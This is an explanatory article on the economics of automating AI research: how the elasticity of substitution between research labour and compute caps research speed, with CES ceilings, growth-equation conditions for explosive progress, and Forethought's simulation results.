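# The elasticity of substitution between researchers, compute and data in AI research

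## What AI research uses, and what it means for one input to replace another

The elasticity of substitution is an economic measure of how easily one input to production can replace another. In AI research, it describes how far a company can make up for a shortage of researchers, computing power or data by using more of the other two. People in the field call computing power "compute", meaning the specialised chips in data centres and the hours they run.

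The question has become practical because AI systems now do part of the thinking that research requires. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has a system to which its staff can hand clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Research labour" means this thinking, whether a person or an AI system does it. If research labour becomes cheap and plentiful while chips and data stay scarce, the pace of research will depend on how much the extra labour can achieve with the existing chips and data.

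### One research cycle

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sorts more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company into six phases in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Researchers decide what to work on, design the idea and its test, build the code and datasets, run the experiment, analyse the results, and communicate the findings.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a company's language models learn little from repetitive web pages, and that filtering the training text more strictly would improve them. Choosing this idea over others and designing a fair test of it takes little besides judgement. A person or an AI agent then writes the filter, produces a filtered copy of the text and prepares an evaluation, a set of questions or tasks that will show whether a model trained on the filtered text is better. So far the project has used a lot of research labour, some data and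 hardly any compute.

To test the filter, the team trains two small models that are alike in everything else and compares their scores. If the model trained on filtered text scores higher, the team repeats the test with larger models and spends more on chips. Skipping this step would be risky because many changes look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones, as Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who cites Paino, points out that the opposite can also happen. In his example, training a model to reason through a problem before answering would plausibly have been a waste of time with something as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, but it matters a great deal in models the size of GPT-4.

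During a run, people or agents watch for faults and restart it when it fails. Afterwards they interpret the scores, which is again research labour. The company then decides whether to use the filter in the main training run for its next model. According to OpenAI, capabilities advance when all the steps succeed together, and a failure at any one can hold up the whole loop.

Most rounds of this cycle are routine. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Favaro and Clark add that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still use compute, which bears directly on substitution.

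Data is both an input to AI research and one of its products. Researchers use it in every experiment and to train the final model, and the whole purpose of a project can be to make a better dataset. Companies buy some of their data from outside suppliers and generate some with their own models. Generating data uses compute, so these companies are already substituting compute for data.

### Three uses of compute

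An AI company's chips do three kinds of work. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, as with the paired models in the example above. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model for release. Inference compute runs the finished model, whether it is answering a customer's question or writing code for the company's own staff.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration. They found that the final run took less than half of the research and development compute budget at the three companies they examined. The popular picture of AI compute includes only training and inference, so it leaves this exploration out.

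Companies can move at least some of their chips from one job to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the chips allotted to one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. A shortage of compute for experiments is therefore partly a choice, because a company can usually free up more by giving up something else.

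Inference compute is especially important to the argument because an automated researcher is a model that somebody has to run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It roughly estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Talk of a flood of automated researchers comes from this estimate. But the first systems to match human experts may have to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, Forethought notes, even ten million copies would be equivalent to only a few thousand people. The flood would then arrive later, as the cost of running each copy fell.

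### Algorithmic efficiency

Judging how fast AI research is going requires a measure of its output, and a common choice is algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given capability level. If a company can train a model as good as last year's with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

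In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the amount of training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. Ho's best guess at Epoch AI is much higher, around ten times a year, with a range from two to fifty. Unlike the GPT-2 comparison, Ho's estimate is meant to include the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. The range is wide partly because few companies publish the compute behind their models. The name is also a little misleading, because Ho thinks that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

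A company can use a gain in algorithmic efficiency to train the same model with less compute, or to train a better model on the chips it already has. Because of the second option, AI could in principle keep improving without new hardware.

### Substitutes and complements

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent. The elasticity of substitution applies this to a choice between two inputs. For example, a bakery might employ bakers and rent ovens. If the rent on ovens rises by one percent relative to wages, the owner has a reason to use slightly more bakers per oven. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the ratio of bakers to ovens then rises. A baker can do little in place of an oven, so the ratio might rise by only 0.2 percent, for an elasticity of 0.2. But a baker can knead dough by hand instead of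 using a mixer, so a one percent rise in the cost of mixers relative to wages might raise the ratio of bakers to mixers by 2 percent, for an elasticity of 2.

Economists call two inputs complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and substitutes when it is above one. The difference matters most when one input grows and the other stays fixed. In a bakery with a fixed number of ovens, a few extra bakers would help by burning fewer loaves and keeping the ovens full overnight. But most of a hundred extra bakers would have nothing to do, because the ovens limit how much bread the shop can bake. Kneading has no such limit, because extra bakers can make more dough by hand without another mixer. In the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, the formula economists most often use for this, an elasticity below one puts a ceiling on output if one input is fixed,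 however much the other grows. At exactly one there is no ceiling, but increasing only one input raises output by a smaller percentage than increasing both by the same percentage would.

An AI company faces the same choice as the bakery, but with researchers and chips. If an hour of chip time becomes more expensive relative to an hour of research labour, the company can put more thought into each experiment. It can check the code for mistakes before a run, debate which ideas most deserve a test, or stop a run once the outcome is clear. If this care saves a lot of chip time, the company will shift heavily towards labour, and the two inputs are substitutes. If the company still has to run nearly all the same experiments, the mix will hardly change, and the inputs are complements.

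The elasticity may well differ from one kind of research to another. Forethought points out that some ways of improving AI need little compute, such as writing better prompts or building better software around a finished model. A new method for training very large models is harder to test without training some large models. Any single figure for the elasticity in AI research is therefore an average over different activities, and it would change if researchers switched to activities that need less compute.

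### The dispute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the disagreement as a short exchange between a sceptic and an advocate of very fast progress. The sceptic argues that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments take compute. A company can use its chips more efficiently, but past a certain point, the sceptic says, adding automated researchers makes no difference because they would all be waiting for the same chips.

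The advocate agrees that researchers will eventually get as much out of each experiment as they can, and won't speed up any further after that. But the pace they have reached by then could be very high, and they could sustain it. The sceptic replies that the pace would fall because ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more experiments, so with a fixed number of chips, even perfectly organised research would slow down over time.

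The advocate's view is that more and better thinking gets more from each machine. Forethought lists several ways this could happen, including removing bugs before a run, choosing more informative experiments, and studying each result in more depth alongside everything already known. Researchers might also learn more from small tests. OpenAI found that it could predict certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that some large experiments are avoidable but doesn't show that most are. Those properties change smoothly with size, and a small test would mislead researchers about the ideas Paino described, which work in small models but fail in large ones.

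Both sides accept that experiments need hardware and that careful thought makes better use of it, but they disagree about how much better. People inside AI companies don't treat the matter as settled either. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and says it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. We would expect this if labour and compute are complements, though it is a judgement from people close to the work, not a measurement.

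Most of the argument has been about compute, but other inputs could run short. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a lack of high-quality data, and a lack of human researchers if AI agents can do only some parts of the job. In each case, the question is how far a great deal of automated thinking can make up for the shortage.

### Why the answer matters

AI has improved in recent years through more compute and better software, which here includes algorithms, data and training methods. Forethought assumes in its simulations that each accounts for about half of the progress. The supply of chips is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, according to the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, but it depends on factories, power and money. Software can improve without waiting for manufacturing, although Forethought expects that there is some physical limit to what AI can do on a fixed amount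 of hardware, and that progress would slow as AI approached it. Once AI systems could do all the thinking in AI research, a company might multiply its research labour many times over before it could install another data centre.

If that labour substitutes well for compute, progress could become very rapid on existing chips. It might even become what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in compute or human staff. Forethought thinks the first systems able to fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within months. Governments, employers and the companies' own safety teams would have less time to adjust. If labour and compute are instead strong complements, adding large numbers of automated researchers would speed up progress only to a limited extent, and further progress would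 require more chips.

The difference also matters for regulation. Most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for instance by tracking who owns large numbers of chips or by requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such rules work best when capability and compute rise together. Forethought warns that rapid software progress would quickly make these measures outdated for the leading developers, because a model below the threshold could soon do what had previously required a model far above it.

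## How an elasticity below one caps the speed of research

We can use the CES function to calculate the limit that a fixed input, such as the bakery's ovens, sets on output. If we know the elasticity of substitution and how much AI research depends on compute today, we can calculate the highest research speed a company could reach with unlimited thinking and no new chips.

### The formula

For two inputs, compute and research labour, the CES function is

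Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, meaning how fast AI software improves. K is experimental compute. The letter comes from the formula's original use, where it stands for capital such as machines and buildings. L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The weight α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much research depends on compute, and labour gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. The exponent ρ (rho) expresses how well the two inputs replace each other, and we can calculate it from the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma):

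ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

An elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1, and an elasticity of 2 gives ρ = 0.5. Complements always have a negative ρ and substitutes a positive one. At an elasticity of exactly one, ρ is zero and the formula breaks down, because it would require dividing by zero. But as ρ gets closer to zero, the results get closer to those of a simpler formula, the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

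Growiec and Mućk (2015), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, also describe the extremes. As σ falls towards zero, output comes to depend only on the scarcer input, so if chips are scarcer, adding researchers achieves nothing. As σ grows without limit, the formula becomes a weighted sum, and enough researchers could replace the chips entirely.

Economists developed the CES function for factories and whole economies, but it can be used for other kinds of production. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to research compute and cognitive labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

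Chips and hours of thought have no common unit, so we can measure each input as a multiple of today's level. For example, L = 10 means ten times today's research labour. When both inputs are 1, the formula gives Y = 1 for any α and ρ, so Y is research speed as a multiple of today's.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a company keeps the compute it has, so that K stays at 1, and adds research labour. The formula becomes

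Y = (α + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If the inputs are complements, ρ is negative, and a large number raised to a negative power is small. With ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is simply 1/L, so a thousand times the labour turns the term into 0.001. As L grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to nothing and leaves

speed ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

This cap is always greater than 1, because α is between 0 and 1 and its exponent is negative. If ρ were positive, the labour term would grow without limit, and so would the speed of research.

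A project that spends half its time on thinking and half waiting for experiments to run illustrates the case of σ = 0.5. If the thinking became instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast, because the experiments would still take as long as before. The formula gives the same ceiling of 2 when α = 0.5 and ρ = −1. With a higher elasticity, the team can also use its extra thinking to get by with fewer or shorter runs, which raises the ceiling.

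Tom Davidson calculated most of the ceilings below in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. They assume that compute and labour have equal weight, so α = 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | Speed ceiling, as a multiple of today's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | about 100 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | none |

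The ceiling rises very steeply as σ approaches one. Suppose an economist estimated the elasticity at 0.8, with a margin of error of 0.1 either way, which would be respectable precision in most fields. Unlimited research labour could then speed up AI research by a factor of about 5 if the true elasticity were 0.7, or 512 if it were 0.9.

If labour stays fixed and compute grows without limit, the ceiling is (1 − α)^(1/ρ), which equals the ceiling for unlimited labour with fixed compute when the weights are equal. An elasticity of 0.71 with equal weights therefore implies that a company with its present staff and unlimited chips could never do research more than 5.7 times as fast as today. Considering whether that limit is plausible is a useful way to check the assumptions.

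### How quickly research approaches the ceiling

No company will ever have unlimited research labour, so it also matters how much of the possible speed-up a limited increase in labour would bring. The next table gives the speed of research for different amounts of labour, again with fixed compute and equal weights.

| Research labour, as a multiple of today's | Speed at σ = 0.71 | Speed at σ = 0.83 | Speed at σ = 1 |
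|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.71, about 17 times today's labour is enough to bring research speed to half its ceiling, and there is little left to gain after the first thousandfold increase. At 0.83 the ceiling is much higher, and reaching half of it takes about 14,000 times today's labour. A company might never get close enough to that ceiling for it to matter, though it would notice diminishing returns even far below it.

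The elasticity has little effect on the speed of research at first. Doubling research labour speeds up research by 38 percent at σ = 0.71 and by 41 percent at σ = 1. Telling these apart after a doubling would require measuring the speed of research to within about two percent, which nobody can do. The early stages of automation could therefore look much the same whether or not there is a low ceiling ahead, and they might last a while if the first automated researchers are as slow as Forethought thinks they could be.

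All these figures assume that the elasticity stays the same while labour grows by a factor of a thousand or more. Growiec and Mućk tested this assumption on data for the American economy since the Second World War and rejected it. They found that the elasticity between capital and labour was about 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declined. It also tended to be lower when there was less capital per unit of labour, after adjusting both for improvements in technology. Adding many automated researchers would leave less compute for each one. If AI research behaved like the American economy, the elasticity would fall as labour grew, and the ceiling would be lower than the table suggests. But AI research may well behave differently, since researchers with little compute each would have a strong reason to invent methods that need less of it.

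### How much weight compute should have

The equal weights in these tables are an assumption, and the ceiling is about as sensitive to α as it is to the elasticity. At the starting point, if a company adds one percent to its compute and changes nothing else, the speed of research rises by α percent.

Nobody has measured α directly, but budgets give a clue. A company that gets more progress from an extra dollar spent on chips than on salaries should shift money to chips until the last dollar spent on each buys the same progress. At that point, compute's share of the research budget equals α. Growiec and Mućk give the general version of this result, which holds when markets are perfectly competitive.

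Whitfill cites figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, showing that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. Compute's share of the total is about 0.59. Using that value for α lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to about 3.8 at an elasticity of 0.71, and from 32 to about 14 at 0.83. Keeping equal weights and lowering the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.79 would reduce the ceiling by as much as the second drop.

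These figures are uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the $1 billion is an accounting figure that spreads the cost of research compute over several years, and OpenAI probably spent about $2 billion on research compute in 2024. OpenAI also spent $3 billion on what it calls training compute. Outsiders don't know how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines the two into $5 billion of research and development compute. Some of the training money probably paid for experiments. If final training runs took less than half of the $5 billion, as at the companies Denain and Wu examined, experiments cost more than $2.5 billion.

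TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* lists the $700 million for salaries among the company's projected costs for 2024. The figure seems to cover all of OpenAI's staff, not just its researchers, which would make it too high for this purpose. But it also leaves out any shares employees receive as pay. The technology news site TechSpot reports, citing later accounts, that OpenAI's research and development cost $7.81 billion in 2024. Subtracting Epoch AI's $5 billion for compute leaves about $2.8 billion, which is the most OpenAI could have paid its researchers if both figures are right.

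Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.9 billion on staff in 2025. The table shows what each way of counting implies.

| What counts as compute and labour | α | Ceiling at σ = 0.71 | Ceiling at σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, by assumption | 0.50 | 5.7 | 32 |
| OpenAI 2024: $1.0 billion research compute, $0.7 billion salaries | 0.59 | 3.8 | 14.2 |
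| OpenAI 2024: $2.0 billion research compute, $0.7 billion salaries | 0.74 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI 2024: $5.0 billion research and training compute, $0.7 billion salaries | 0.88 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI 2024: $2.5 billion for experiments, $2.8 billion for labour | 0.47 | 6.5 | 42.8 |
| Anthropic 2025: $4.1 billion research and training compute, $2.9 billion staff | 0.59 | 3.8 | 14.5 |

The row that uses all $5 billion is the least suitable because it counts final training runs as experiments and leaves out part of researchers' pay. Even without that row, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 ranges from below 5 to above 40, so an argument about ceilings based only on the elasticity is incomplete.

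Budget shares also may not measure α at all. Using them this way assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says that it has consistently had less compute than its customers demand. If a company can't get all the chips it wants, an extra chip is worth more to it than the price, and the budget share understates α. If instead it couldn't find enough good researchers, an extra researcher would be worth more to it than the salary, and the budget share would overstate α.

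### Why the starting point matters

The weight α describes how much research depends on compute at one particular ratio of labour to chips, and it changes when that ratio does. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, show that without a fixed baseline the weight in a CES function has no clear meaning, because it depends on both the elasticity and the units used to measure the inputs. Once there is a baseline, the weight is capital's share of income at that point, or in our case compute's share of research spending.

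For example, if labour and compute start with equal weights and the elasticity is 0.71, a tenfold increase in research labour makes research 2.4 times as fast. Compute is then scarcer relative to labour, so another one percent of compute would speed up research by about 0.72 percent, compared with 0.5 percent before the increase. If we treat this as a new starting point, the weight on compute is 0.72 and the ceiling is 2.3 times the new speed, which is still about 5.7 times the original speed. Keeping the old weight of 0.5 would wrongly put the ceiling at 5.7 times the new speed, or about 14 times the original.

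For the same reason, we can't use a 2024 budget to work out the ceiling on research that starts from 2026 resources. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. Unless labour has grown at the same rate as compute, the weight will have changed.

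### The argument over an elasticity of 0.7

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* is the best-known use of these ideas to argue against very rapid AI progress. It accepts that a self-sustaining acceleration might be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but argues that research also needs data from experiments, and therefore compute. It notes that among several kinds of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both around three to four times a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that the match between these rates can't establish how far thinking could replace experiments.

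Epoch AI says that no good estimate of the elasticity exists for AI research, so it draws on estimates from other parts of the economy. One estimate, for labour and capital in American manufacturing, is 0.7. According to Epoch AI, an elasticity that low would be enough to make an acceleration driven by software alone "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that this evidence is weak and that it can't rule out an elasticity of one or more. It concludes that an acceleration on fixed hardware should be considered unlikely by default.

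Epoch AI doesn't show how it arrived at the factor of ten, so Davidson tried to reconstruct the calculation. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4, which with equal weights means AI research could never go more than about six times as fast as today. It would also slow down as it approached that speed because new ideas get harder to find.

Davidson thinks the ceiling is higher, and he estimates the elasticity from it. He considers how much faster AI software would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined AI companies today but had to work with the existing chips. After discussing this with AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and is somewhat doubtful of anything below 30. With equal weights, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.3 and a ceiling of 30 to a ρ of about −0.2. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which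 means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

This is a judgement about a situation that nobody has observed. Davidson calls the note rough and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept that the ceiling is low. Still, the approach makes the disagreement concrete. Few people have an opinion about whether ρ is −0.4 or −0.2, but someone who works with these systems might have a reasonable view on whether unlimited help could make their research more than six times as fast.

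The preferred range for ρ, however, assumes equal weights. If α is 0.59, as the reported OpenAI figures suggest, a ceiling of at least 10 requires a ρ above −0.23, and a ceiling of at least 30 requires a ρ above −0.16. Giving compute more weight while keeping Davidson's intuitions about speed therefore implies an even higher elasticity. With the same α, a ρ of about −0.2 gives a ceiling of about 14, well below the level that Davidson finds plausible.

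Davidson also argues that the exact value within this range makes little difference until research labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. It seems to matter well before then. With a hundred times today's labour, research goes 6 times as fast at the bottom of the range and 10 times as fast at the top. With a thousand times the labour, it goes 10 times as fast at the bottom and 32 times as fast at the top, a more than threefold difference.

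### Speed and total progress

Davidson's reconstruction doesn't quite match Epoch AI's claim, because the ceiling of 6 limits how fast AI software can improve, while Epoch AI's factor of ten refers to how much it improves before the acceleration ends. A limit on speed doesn't by itself limit the total improvement. In the GPT-2 example from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a tenfold improvement would take about two and a half years. At 5.7 times that speed, it would take a little over five months, and the next tenfold improvement would take just as long, provided ideas didn't become harder to find.

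The claim makes more sense if Epoch AI meant that progress would stop accelerating, not that it would stop. A self-sustaining acceleration depends on a loop in which better software supplies more research labour, which produces better software. The loop weakens if extra labour adds less to the speed of research. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.71, one percent more labour at first adds 0.5 percent to the speed, but only 0.28 percent once labour has grown tenfold. An acceleration that could barely sustain itself at the start could well end by then, even though research was still at less than half its maximum speed. This is a guess at Epoch AI's reasoning.

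Forethought's simulations of self-improving AI use separate numbers for how much faster research becomes when AI systems first take it over, whether progress then speeds up or slows down, and how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits. The CES ceiling directly restricts the first of these but does not limit the third. Research that never exceeded six times today's speed could therefore still take software to its limits, given enough time and enough ideas that can be tested on the available chips.

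## How a cap on speed limits the total gain from self-improvement

How far self-improvement can go on a fixed stock of chips depends on how software and research labour feed back on each other over time. Whitfill and Wu model this feedback by putting the CES function inside an equation for the growth of AI software.

### The growth equation

The equation is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, treated here as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which A grows. F is the CES function of experimental compute K and research labour L, and the constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace. The previous section treated F's output as the speed of research. Here it is research effort, and the exponents φ and λ determine how much speed that effort produces.

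The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect later ones. If φ is 1, the same effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. At φ = 0.8, for example, each doubling of A reduces the percentage gain from a given effort by about 13 percent.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, usually called "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work, so at λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces both this idea and "fishing out" to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones.

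Whitfill and Wu then suppose that a company has an AI system able to do everything its researchers do. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research labour is therefore proportional to A, apart from the human staff's contribution, which soon becomes negligible. This assumption skips the period in which AI can do only part of the job. For that period, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets separate conditions on the efficiency of AI and on the share of tasks it can perform.

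The two exponents also give the returns to research, which are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If effort grows at a steady rate, the extra effort speeds up progress in proportion to λ, while new ideas become harder to find, which slows progress in proportion to 1 − φ. Progress settles at the rate where these effects balance, and algorithmic efficiency, A, then grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as effort. With φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.6, the returns are 0.6/0.2, or 3.

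### When growth becomes explosive

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = θ × A^(φ − 1) × F(K, L)^λ

Growth is explosive if this rate keeps rising in proportion to some positive power of A. In the formula, A then reaches infinity at a finite date. Whether that happens depends on how research effort scales with A when A is very large and compute is fixed. In the table, α is the weight on compute, as before.

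| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort when A is very large | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Proportional to A | φ + λ above 1 |
| σ = 1 | Proportional to A^(1 − α) | φ + (1 − α)λ above 1 |
| σ below 1 | Stuck at a ceiling | φ above 1 |

If labour and compute are substitutes, automated researchers can eventually make up for the shortage of compute, and research effort grows as fast as their number. The condition then requires returns to research above 1. At an elasticity of one, a one percent increase in labour raises research effort by only 1 − α percent, so the feedback loop is weaker and the condition is harder to meet.

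If labour and compute are complements, research effort approaches a ceiling, and adding more automated researchers stops mattering. The growth rate can then keep rising only if discoveries make later discoveries easier, with φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu call this "fairly implausible", because even without automation, a fixed number of human researchers with a fixed number of chips would improve their algorithms by a larger percentage every year, without limit.

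Evidence from other fields does not support a φ above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. If AI research is similar, the possibility of explosive growth depends on σ, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ from company spending range from below 1 to above 1.

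Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems do the research that makes chips faster. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. In the model, chip speed becomes infinite after four years, which no real process can achieve. Ord shows that a loop with separate steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if its steps shrink towards zero length quickly enough. If every step takes at least a week, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

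Training a new model is one such step, and it can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The conditions in the table are therefore best read as a test of whether progress would keep speeding up until something outside the equation stopped it.

### A worked example

Suppose φ is 0.8, λ is 0.6, and compute and labour start with equal weights. A starts at 1, and the automated researchers at first supply exactly as much labour as the human staff did. Compute stays at 1 and labour is equal to A, so the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value is

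A^(−0.2) × (0.5 + 0.5A^ρ)^(0.6/ρ)

At the start, a one percent improvement in A adds 0.5 percent to research effort. Some of that effort is duplicated, so it makes progress only 0.3 percent faster. The improvement also makes new ideas harder to find, which slows progress by 0.2 percent, so progress speeds up slightly. But as A rises, each further one percent improvement adds less to research effort. Once it adds only a third of a percent, the two effects cancel and progress stops speeding up. This happens when A^ρ has fallen to one half.

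At an elasticity of 0.83, the growth rate peaks at only about 1.19 times its starting value, when A reaches 32. At 0.71, it peaks at 1.09 times its starting value, when A reaches about 5.7. The next table shows the growth rate as A increases further.

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Growth rate at σ = 0.71 | Growth rate at σ = 0.83 | Growth rate at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
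| 10 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 3.2 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, the acceleration ends before efficiency has improved tenfold, as Epoch AI claimed. Efficiency keeps growing after that, and once research effort is close to its ceiling, it grows roughly in proportion to the fifth power of time. That is fast, but slower than any exponential in the long run.

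Suppose that A initially grows at a rate that would double it every month. If that rate never changed, a 100,000-fold improvement would take just under 17 months. With an elasticity of one, it takes about 10 months. With an elasticity of 0.83, it takes about 17 months, because the early acceleration and the later slowdown nearly cancel out. With an elasticity of 0.71, it takes about 27 months.

The turning point also depends heavily on the returns to research, r. Progress speeds up until an extra percent of labour adds 1/r percent to effort. With equal weights, this happens when A reaches (r − 1)^(−1/ρ). Returns of 5 would move the turning point from 32 to 1,024 at an elasticity of 0.83, and from 5.7 to 32 at 0.71. With returns of 2 or less, progress would not speed up at either elasticity.

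### A sudden arrival of researchers

In the example, research labour grows only as fast as the software improves. A company might instead gain far more labour at once, if its first fully automated researcher is cheap enough to run in huge numbers. With a thousand times as much labour and the rest of the example unchanged, progress would immediately be about 2.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.71, 4.1 times at 0.83, and 7.9 times at 1.

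This is a one-time jump. At elasticities of 0.71 and 0.83, progress would start to slow immediately afterwards, because labour would already be so plentiful that adding more could no longer offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress would keep speeding up after the jump only at an elasticity of one. The jump is still much larger than the peaks of 1.09 and 1.19 in the example. Progress would stay faster than before the jump until A had improved about 20,000-fold at an elasticity of 0.83, or about 170-fold at 0.71.

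Unlimited labour from the first day gives an upper limit on the gain. Research effort would then be at its ceiling of 32 or 5.7, and duplicated effort would reduce the speed-up to 8 or 2.8. Over time, efficiency would follow

A = (1 + 0.2 × S × g × t)^5

where S is the speed-up, g is the growth rate before automation and t is time. Forethought judges that the efficiency of language models has recently doubled about every six months, which is a fourfold gain in a year. Starting from that pace, the largest possible gain in the first year is about 18-fold at an elasticity of 0.71 and about 350-fold at 0.83.

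A lot of progress can therefore happen within a year even if its speed is capped. The limits also depend on how much effort is assumed to be duplicated. If λ were 1, meaning that no effort was wasted, the limit at 0.83 would be about 94,000-fold.

### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulated the self-improvement loop for Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company fully automates its AI research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour then grows in proportion to software quality, while experimental compute stays fixed.

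The elasticity of substitution in the simulation is one, so extra labour has diminishing returns but there is no speed ceiling. The returns to research fall by the same amount with each doubling of software and reach zero at software's fundamental limits.

They ran the simulation many times, drawing its main inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
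| Returns to research, after allowing for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Speed gained from extra labour (percent per one percent of labour) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The medians correspond to a φ of 0.75 and a λ of 0.6, with equal weights on compute and labour. With these values, each doubling of software at first takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. On the median estimate, progress starts to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

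The simulation gives a 57 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and an 18 percent chance that at least ten years of progress will. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months are 41 and 12 percent. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at the recent rate, and half of that progress came from more compute. Since the simulation adds no compute, software would have to advance six times as fast as it recently has to produce three years of overall progress in one year.

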